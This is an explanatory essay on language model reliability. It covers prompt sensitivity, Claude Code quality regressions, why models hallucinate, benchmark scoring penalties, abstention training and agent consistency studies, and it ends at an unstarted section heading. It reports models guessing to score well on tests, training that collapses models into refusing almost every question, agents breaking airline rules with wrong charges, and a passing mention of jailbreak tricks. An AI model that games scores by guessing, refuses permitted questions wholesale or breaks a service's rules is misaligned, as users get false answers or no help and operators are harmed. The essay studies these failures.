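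Rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning can also change a model's answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing only capitalization, spacing or separators affected scores. In one evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. Much of this evidence comes from old models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer ones need less careful phrasing but can still react to the requested format, the order of a conversation or the tools available.

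Rewording a prompt doesn't always change how a model responds. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on choices such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Across 262 paraphrases that had passed a check for equivalence, the researchers found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the dog first. They caution that other rewordings might still have an effect. The strict check may partly explain the result, because people often change the meaning of a request when they think they are only rephrasing it.

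### When the provider changes something

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse, though many of them had changed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

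This second fault was an ordinary software bug. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A code change on 10 April fixed the bug.

The third change was a written instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April, limiting Claude's final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limit had reduced programming performance by 3%, which nobody could have found out by reading the instruction. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

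A user who gets a bad answer from a language model can't easily tell whether the cause is chance or a change in the product. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first towards editing code first. Few users keep records on that scale. Anthropic said that early reports of problems were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of answers in August and early September 2025, and that these also looked like normal variation at first.

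Providers may also release a new version of a model under an old name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests can return slightly different responses, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. Online spreadsheets also get updates that users didn't request, but users can reasonably expect column totals to be correct afterwards.

### Are the mistakes like ours?

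People make mistakes in ways that other people have learned to anticipate. Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human errors tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well answer "I don't know" to the next. Casinos rotate their dealers because tiredness and distraction make errors more likely, and surgical teams count their instruments to avoid leaving any inside the patient.

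Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors seem to come at random, without clustering around particular topics, and that the models sound just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If so, a manager can't assume that a model that understands profit margins will also get the simple parts of a business plan right.

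Some language model errors resemble human mistakes. People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, as pollsters know. Models tend to repeat familiar names and lose track of the middle of long documents, which has parallels in human memory. Some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on people, but spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard symbols would not.

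Later work suggests that earlier accounts overstated the randomness of language model errors. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for groups in which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Errors do cluster, then, but most fell outside these groups. In a user study, people who had learned a model's weak spots became better at anticipating its failures. Both models are now old, and a list of weak spots has to be redone for each new model.

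The difficulty of a question also helps predict whether a model will get it wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that they did better on those that human experts had rated as easier. This suggests that errors are not spread evenly across everything a model knows.

Language models can also make one kind of error more often than others. In *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models understand implied meaning in Indian languages, models that got a question wrong chose the literal reading 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. *PILAPS* (2026) found the same tendency in English and Chinese. People made literal errors too, but the models made proportionally more of them. Someone checking a model's reading of a sarcastic email could therefore watch for overly literal interpretations.

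Other experiments find closer similarities between human and model errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models made similar mistakes on everyday reasoning problems, including some pairs of problems that differed by a single word. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that models made different kinds of error in proportions similar to people's, although the order of the tasks affected models less consistently than it affected people.

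The claim that language models' errors lack signs of ignorance has held up better. In *SciPredict*, the models' ratings of their own confidence were unreliable, although experts' ratings of difficulty did predict the models' success. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added irrelevant details to questions from a graduate economics exam, and the details hurt the models' performance most on problems they had rated as easy. A model's internal activity may contain some of the missing warning, but a person reading the answer doesn't see it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses that activity to predict, before the model answers, whether it will succeed.

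Whether errors are predictable also depends on the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong option in all 30 runs, while much of the error is variance if its answers scatter among the options. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, bigger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

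When a model stops making its consistent mistakes, it makes fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those that remain are erratic. Variance can therefore make up a larger share of a model's error without the model getting worse. However, erratic errors are the hardest for users to learn to avoid.

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. This reduces variance, but for a question with two possible answers, it improves accuracy only if the model is right more often than not. If the model is right in 70% of independent attempts, the majority of five attempts will be right about 84% of the time. If it is right in only 30% of attempts, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which case applies.

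## Why do language models state falsehoods confidently?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The paper gives two reasons why the model did not reply "I don't know". A model that learns from text has gaps in its knowledge, which it fills with plausible inventions, and the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in what gets blamed for these falsehoods.

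### Gaps left by pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text. This stage is called "pretraining", and the model it produces is called a "base model". Some of a base model's errors come from falsehoods in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make errors even if every statement in the text were true.

Their proof uses the model to sort true statements from false ones. Half of the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are a million plausible falsehoods, the sorter accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above one in a million and rejects it otherwise. The theorem connects the two error rates:

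model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods make up only half of the sorting test. Each of the million falsehoods is one two-millionth of the test, but if the sorter accepts it, the model generates it more than one time in a million. The sorter can also make mistakes by rejecting true statements. If the true statements it rejects make up 10% of the training text, it gets 5% of the test wrong. If the model matches its training text, about 10% of its output will also be statements below the cut-off. Most of that output must be false, because there are relatively few true statements and each one below the cut-off has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being generated.

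The term δ measures how far the model departs from this match, and is a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If δ were large, simply scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would reduce that penalty.

Birthdays that appear nowhere in the training data are the extreme case. A calibrated model has no information about them, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then falls just below the cut-off, so the sorter rejects them all, including the true birthdays, and gets half the test wrong. Doubling that 50% error rate and subtracting 1/364, the ratio of true to false dates, gives 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked at random would be wrong.

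To estimate how common such gaps are, the paper counts the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are of species she has caught only once. About a fifth of her next catches will probably be of species she has never caught. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model should get at least roughly that share wrong. It may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, so those needn't be the ones it gets wrong.

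The 20% figure is rough because it omits correction terms that depend on the amount of data. With perfect calibration, these terms lower it to about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million.

The bound depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, and each answer must have only one possible wording. Questions must come from the same distribution as the training examples, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They expect even more errors when this assumption fails, but don't prove it.

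The bound also requires the model to be calibrated. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would no longer match its training text. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the text wouldn't prevent falsehoods either, because a calibrated model would say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text and still answer the other questions. Further training can break this calibration, so the bound applies to base models but not necessarily to finished chatbots.

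Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, so a sorter can learn to reject "Greatings" almost without error. Twice its error rate is still close to zero, so the bound doesn't force a model to make many spelling mistakes. Capital cities follow no such pattern, but the training text mentions each of them many times, so hardly any appear only once. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the difference to labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs would let it work out each pet's birthday.

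Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task, not because it lacks facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Invented references to books and articles may also come from a poorly suited model, since most publications are mentioned in several places. A database of titles would be more reliable.

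### Why guessing pays

Training after pretraining removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *q* of being right scores *q* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

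OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Nine of the ten influential tests examined in the Nature article give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with invented facts gets 5 or 6.

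The remedy is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

which is above zero only when *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, a tester sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The preprint gives it as 2, which is a misprint.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and abstaining is better.

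| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers, as have some Indian entrance exams. Candidates know the rule before they start, but language model tests with such penalties have usually applied them without stating them in the instructions.

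### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Stating the rule lets the tester choose any penalty without settling which one is right in general. The rule can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors, with *t* points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive.

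In February 2026, researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

When the questions did not state a scoring rule, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models. The published scores show both its drawbacks and its benefits.

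| Model | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 10 | about 19 |
| GPT-5 | about 7 | about 30 |
| Grok 4 | about 13 | about 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 3 | about 10 |

Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but a leaderboard based on accuracy counts only correct answers. Under open rubrics, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain.

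With one exception, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. Without the added method, each model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. A high abstention rate can therefore come from the prompt's wording and have little to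 do with the stakes.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions about whether to answer. Their stated confidence stayed steady as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they kept answering even when that penalty far exceeded the reward for a right one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore doesn't reveal its scoring rule to the products it tests, which look up documents before answering. The rule deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile from 80% confidence. Because the rule is hidden, the test measures how readily each product declines to answer as sold.

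The claim that leaderboards cause the guessing is plausible but less well supported than the arithmetic. Developers choose models partly by their scores, and the audit shows what those scores reward. But no model in the Nature experiment was trained under a different score, and OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers also set the rewards they use in training and don't have to copy a leaderboard's scoring.

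### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalization. They number all possible questions, along with the models in any list that a program could generate. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question *n* differs from the answers that all of the first *n* models give to it, every model is wrong infinitely often.

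The "truth" in this proof is constructed to contradict the models, unlike an ordinary fact such as a birthday. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds a case with a genuine question, whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that answers every case correctly, which is impossible.

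A model that would get infinitely many possible questions wrong can still make errors extremely rarely. Suppose half of all questions asked are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 words, but only about one in a million questions asked would be that long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even though the theorem of Xu and colleagues still holds.

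Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples, and they concede that it can need a huge amount of data. Twenty-six letters and a space already form more than 200 trillion ten-character strings. The result shows that the inevitability theorem doesn't explain the errors people meet in practice, but it doesn't provide a feasible way to remove them.

A model can also abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't cover models with access to outside knowledge. They claim only that a model that answers some unfamiliar questions will be wrong in some possible world. That is true, but it gives no error rate for the actual world, so a company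 can't use it to excuse a model that invents a birthday.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A useful model has to abstain on the right questions. Most recent attempts to train models to do this use reinforcement learning, in which a program samples several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this sets the same threshold for every question: answering scores better on average than abstaining if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

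*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, the size of the reward for declining to answer controlled the trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations. This supports the idea that scoring affects how much models guess, at least when the score is used in training.

Rewarding a model for refusing to answer can easily make it refuse too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models trained to search for answers, a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time. Models that had some prior training on examples did not collapse like this, but larger rewards for refusing greatly reduced how many questions they answered correctly, even though the answers they did give were more likely to be right. *KARL* (2026) calls the collapse an "abstention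 trap". Early in training, the model responds to many questions with only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always gets the higher score on those questions, so the model may stop answering altogether.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) estimate how large a reward for "I don't know" makes a model collapse into abstaining. They trained a small model that initially got 70.1% of its answers to school mathematics problems right. If a right answer earns 1 point, answering earns about 0.7 points on average, so a reward above 0.7 for "I don't know" pushes the model towards abstaining. This can sustain itself, because a model that rarely answers gets little practice and doesn't improve. A model can still recover from a reward slightly above 0.7 if its answers improve quickly enough. In a test on logic problems, training the model first with a large reward for checked answers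 and then reducing that reward prevented a similar collapse.

Some developers want one model that can follow any confidence threshold a user states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) puts the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty into the training reward for this purpose. It also cites an objection that a model of limited size can't learn the best behaviour for every penalty at once.

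Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The separate program beat a filter based on the model's own confidence, while their reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains. On one question set, NQ-Open, even the separate program scored lower than always abstaining.

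### Which errors are the maker's responsibility?

A language model can't learn a birthday that appears nowhere in its training data. Any model that learns from data has such gaps, and a larger model or cleaner text wouldn't close them. A search tool could fill some, but it couldn't find a birthday that isn't listed anywhere. Makers are responsible for other errors, because they choose the training text, including any falsehoods in it, and the design that makes a model bad at counting letters.

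A chatbot that doesn't know someone's birthday can say so instead of guessing. Whether it guesses depends on the rewards its maker used in training, the tests used to choose which version to release, and how readily the finished product abstains. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. By that standard, it is a mistake to score a wrong answer the same as no answer. OpenAI's figures also suggest that wrong answers are partly avoidable, since per 100 questions its newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only two fewer right ones. The models differ in other ways, so abstention may not account for all of the improvement.

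Makers can't yet prevent every wrong guess without also withholding many right answers, and the abstention experiments show how badly a crude attempt can turn out. So it would be unfair to blame makers for each error. But they are responsible for how much weight they give to errors, and giving them none is hard to defend in a product that people use to look up facts. The maker is responsible for the 27% in Illingworth's summary, because a summary doesn't need a percentage and Claude could have left it out.

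## How often do current models fail?

A language model's failure rate depends on the questions asked and the denominator the tester uses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor of its current GPT-6.2 Astra, has a hallucination rate of 51% in one published test and 2% in another.

### Facts from memory

The 51% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test covers business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language model generated the first version's 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources. In October 2026 the company dropped the questions that had become too easy, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for the harder set.

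An answer can be correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a model can also decline to answer. The company defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions, so it leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are wrong. If another model gets ten right and nine wrong and declines the remaining 81, its rate is 10%, but almost half of its answers are wrong.

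When GPT-6 Astra didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time rather than declining to answer. The figure was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra had improved without losing accuracy.

The 2% figure comes from OpenAI's launch post. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of that post and found that the rate had been 4.2% until shortly before the launch and 2% about two hours later. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 51% and the 2% come from different tests, so both can be right, but a user learns little from either without knowing what it is a percentage of.

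AA-Omniscience also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A declined question counts as zero. This matches the scoring rule in the previous section with a penalty of 1, under which answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Anthropic's current Fable 5.2, scored 46 with 68% right, so it got about 22% wrong. Fable got more questions right, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. The eight-point gap in net score reflects little of that difference in error rates. Someone who can check each answer might prefer Fable, but Carbon looks like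 a much better choice for someone who can't.

The best scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro led a later Artificial Analysis ranking with 33. The current best score, 54, is on harder questions.

More knowledge hasn't always meant fewer errors, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but it also guessed more often. Its wrong answers rose by the same amount, from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. One would expect both results if developers still care more about increasing right answers than reducing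 wrong ones.

These figures come from deliberately hard questions that the models have to answer from memory, whereas many chatbots can search the web. The figures therefore don't measure how often models make errors in ordinary chats.

### News

Models still make errors when they can search for information. For a study published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or didn't appear in the article.

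In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was bad sourcing, such as citing an article that doesn't support the claim. Serious inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

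Broadcasters have an interest in this result because the assistants compete with them for readers. The models behind the assistants have changed several times since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the assistants perform in late 2026. They are still a useful warning that a "problem" can mean an invented fact or a missing link.

### The same task five times

These tests give little evidence of whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Rabanser and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is the most thorough study of this question. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks.

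The researchers took 165 questions from a test called GAIA. The questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and deals with simulated customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. On the full set, an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident in its answer could be marked both wrong and overconfident.

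Every agent attempted every task five times. The models ran at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, so most of the remaining variation between those runs came from causes such as batching.

| Dimension | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task under the same conditions | Low, with little improvement; small models were often as consistent as large ones |
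| Robustness | Reworded the request, changed data formats, and injected errors into 20% of calls to tools | Most agents coped with errors and new formats, but rewording hurt some of them badly |
| Predictability | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task | Calibration improved; telling successes from failures improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules and judge their severity | Recent models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

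Surprisingly, an agent that recovers from a server error can still struggle with a reworded request. On GAIA, rewording the questions cut one agent's success rate by about a third, while another did no worse than before. An airline agent has fewer ways to go wrong than one working on GAIA, where Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the misunderstanding.

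Their outcome-consistency scale gives each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate. Over five runs, a task scores 0.36 if four runs succeed, 0.04 if two or three succeed, and 1 only if all five succeed or all five fail.

This makes the scale harsher than a percentage, but an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still average 0.20 over five runs, not zero. Four or five of its results would sometimes match by chance.

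The consistency scores in an earlier preprint of the paper were too low because of a mistake in the formula. It estimated variation in a way that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as a coin toss. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, explains the correction.

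An agent can score high on consistency and still fail most of its tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 20.5% for that old model. Its outcome consistency was 0.76 because it reliably failed most of the tasks. In the GAIA table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent succeeded in 12.9% of attempts and the most accurate in 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

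### Did reliability stand still?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They exclude safety because an average would hide rare disasters. They conclude that over two years of development, accuracy improved a lot but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On the dashboard, accuracy across both tests ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

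Failures became much rarer but not much easier to anticipate. If reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, the rise in accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% is an enormous improvement. The researchers deliberately leave accuracy out of their measure because they want to know how orderly an agent's failures are, however many there are. That choice partly explains the narrow range of scores, since an agent that always fails can score well for failing consistently and for doing no worse when a request is reworded.

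Confidence ratings show the same split. Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, and Claude models do especially well at this. On GAIA, though, when one of the most accurate agent's successes was paired with one of its failures, the success had the higher rating only about 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the ratings were little help in telling which answers to trust. On τ-bench, accepting only an agent's most confident answers brought little or no improvement for most models.

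Safety improved more clearly. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Their violations had similar average severity, at 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

The study has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and each set used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The safety scores depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-4o. The study also set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

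Even a careful test of reliability can have bugs that look like the model's mistakes or successes. The GAIA scaffold let some agents find the answers on public websites, and others could have read them in a file that the researchers had left accessible. A missing component also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

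The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have all released newer models since. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable by the researchers' measure. It is not yet known whether accuracy is still improving without reliability in Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2.

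Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim total confidence, but reply that this applies only at perfect accuracy.

The reply understates how much accuracy limits inconsistency. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, so accuracy sets a minimum for consistency. That minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Some models have reached that range on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test. An agent that did this well on its actual job could not be very inconsistent.

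However, of the AA-Omniscience questions that the same model didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to half. Near-perfect results in one area don't carry over to another, and a user with a mixed set of tasks still needs to know which answers to doubt. So far, the objection holds mainly for consistency on tasks that a model has nearly mastered.

### Once, or every time

Two similar-looking measures give very different impressions of the same agent. The measure pass@*k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* counts it only if all of them do. For a task with success rate *p* and independent attempts,

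pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 33%. A test averages these values over its tasks, so the gap is smaller if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others.

Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs per task, these figures imply that the model solved at least three quarters of the tasks at least once, but at most about half of them every time.

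The right measure depends on whether there is a way to identify a successful attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try five times and keep the proof that passes. An airline using a model to help five customers with the same problem needs all five attempts to succeed, because each customer gets only one. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often all *k* attempts succeed, along with the average success rate.

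The research group METR measures the same difference in another way. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In August 2025, METR estimated these lengths for GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80%. That November, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about twice as long at 50% (4 hours 49 minutes) but almost the same at 80% (27 minutes).

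If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% length would be about a third of the 50% length, or roughly 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The estimated 80% length was only 27 minutes, which suggests that the model failed at short tasks more often than it would under a constant risk. However, METR's estimate of the 50% length was very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to over 20 hours. Both models are now more than a year old, and their successors can finish much longer tasks. The most impressive headline figures are still lengths at 50% success, meaning that the agent fails at about half of the tasks of that length.

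An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is far less reliable than a light switch. Showing that an agent succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row, which is more than the number of GAIA and τ-bench tasks in the Princeton study combined.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

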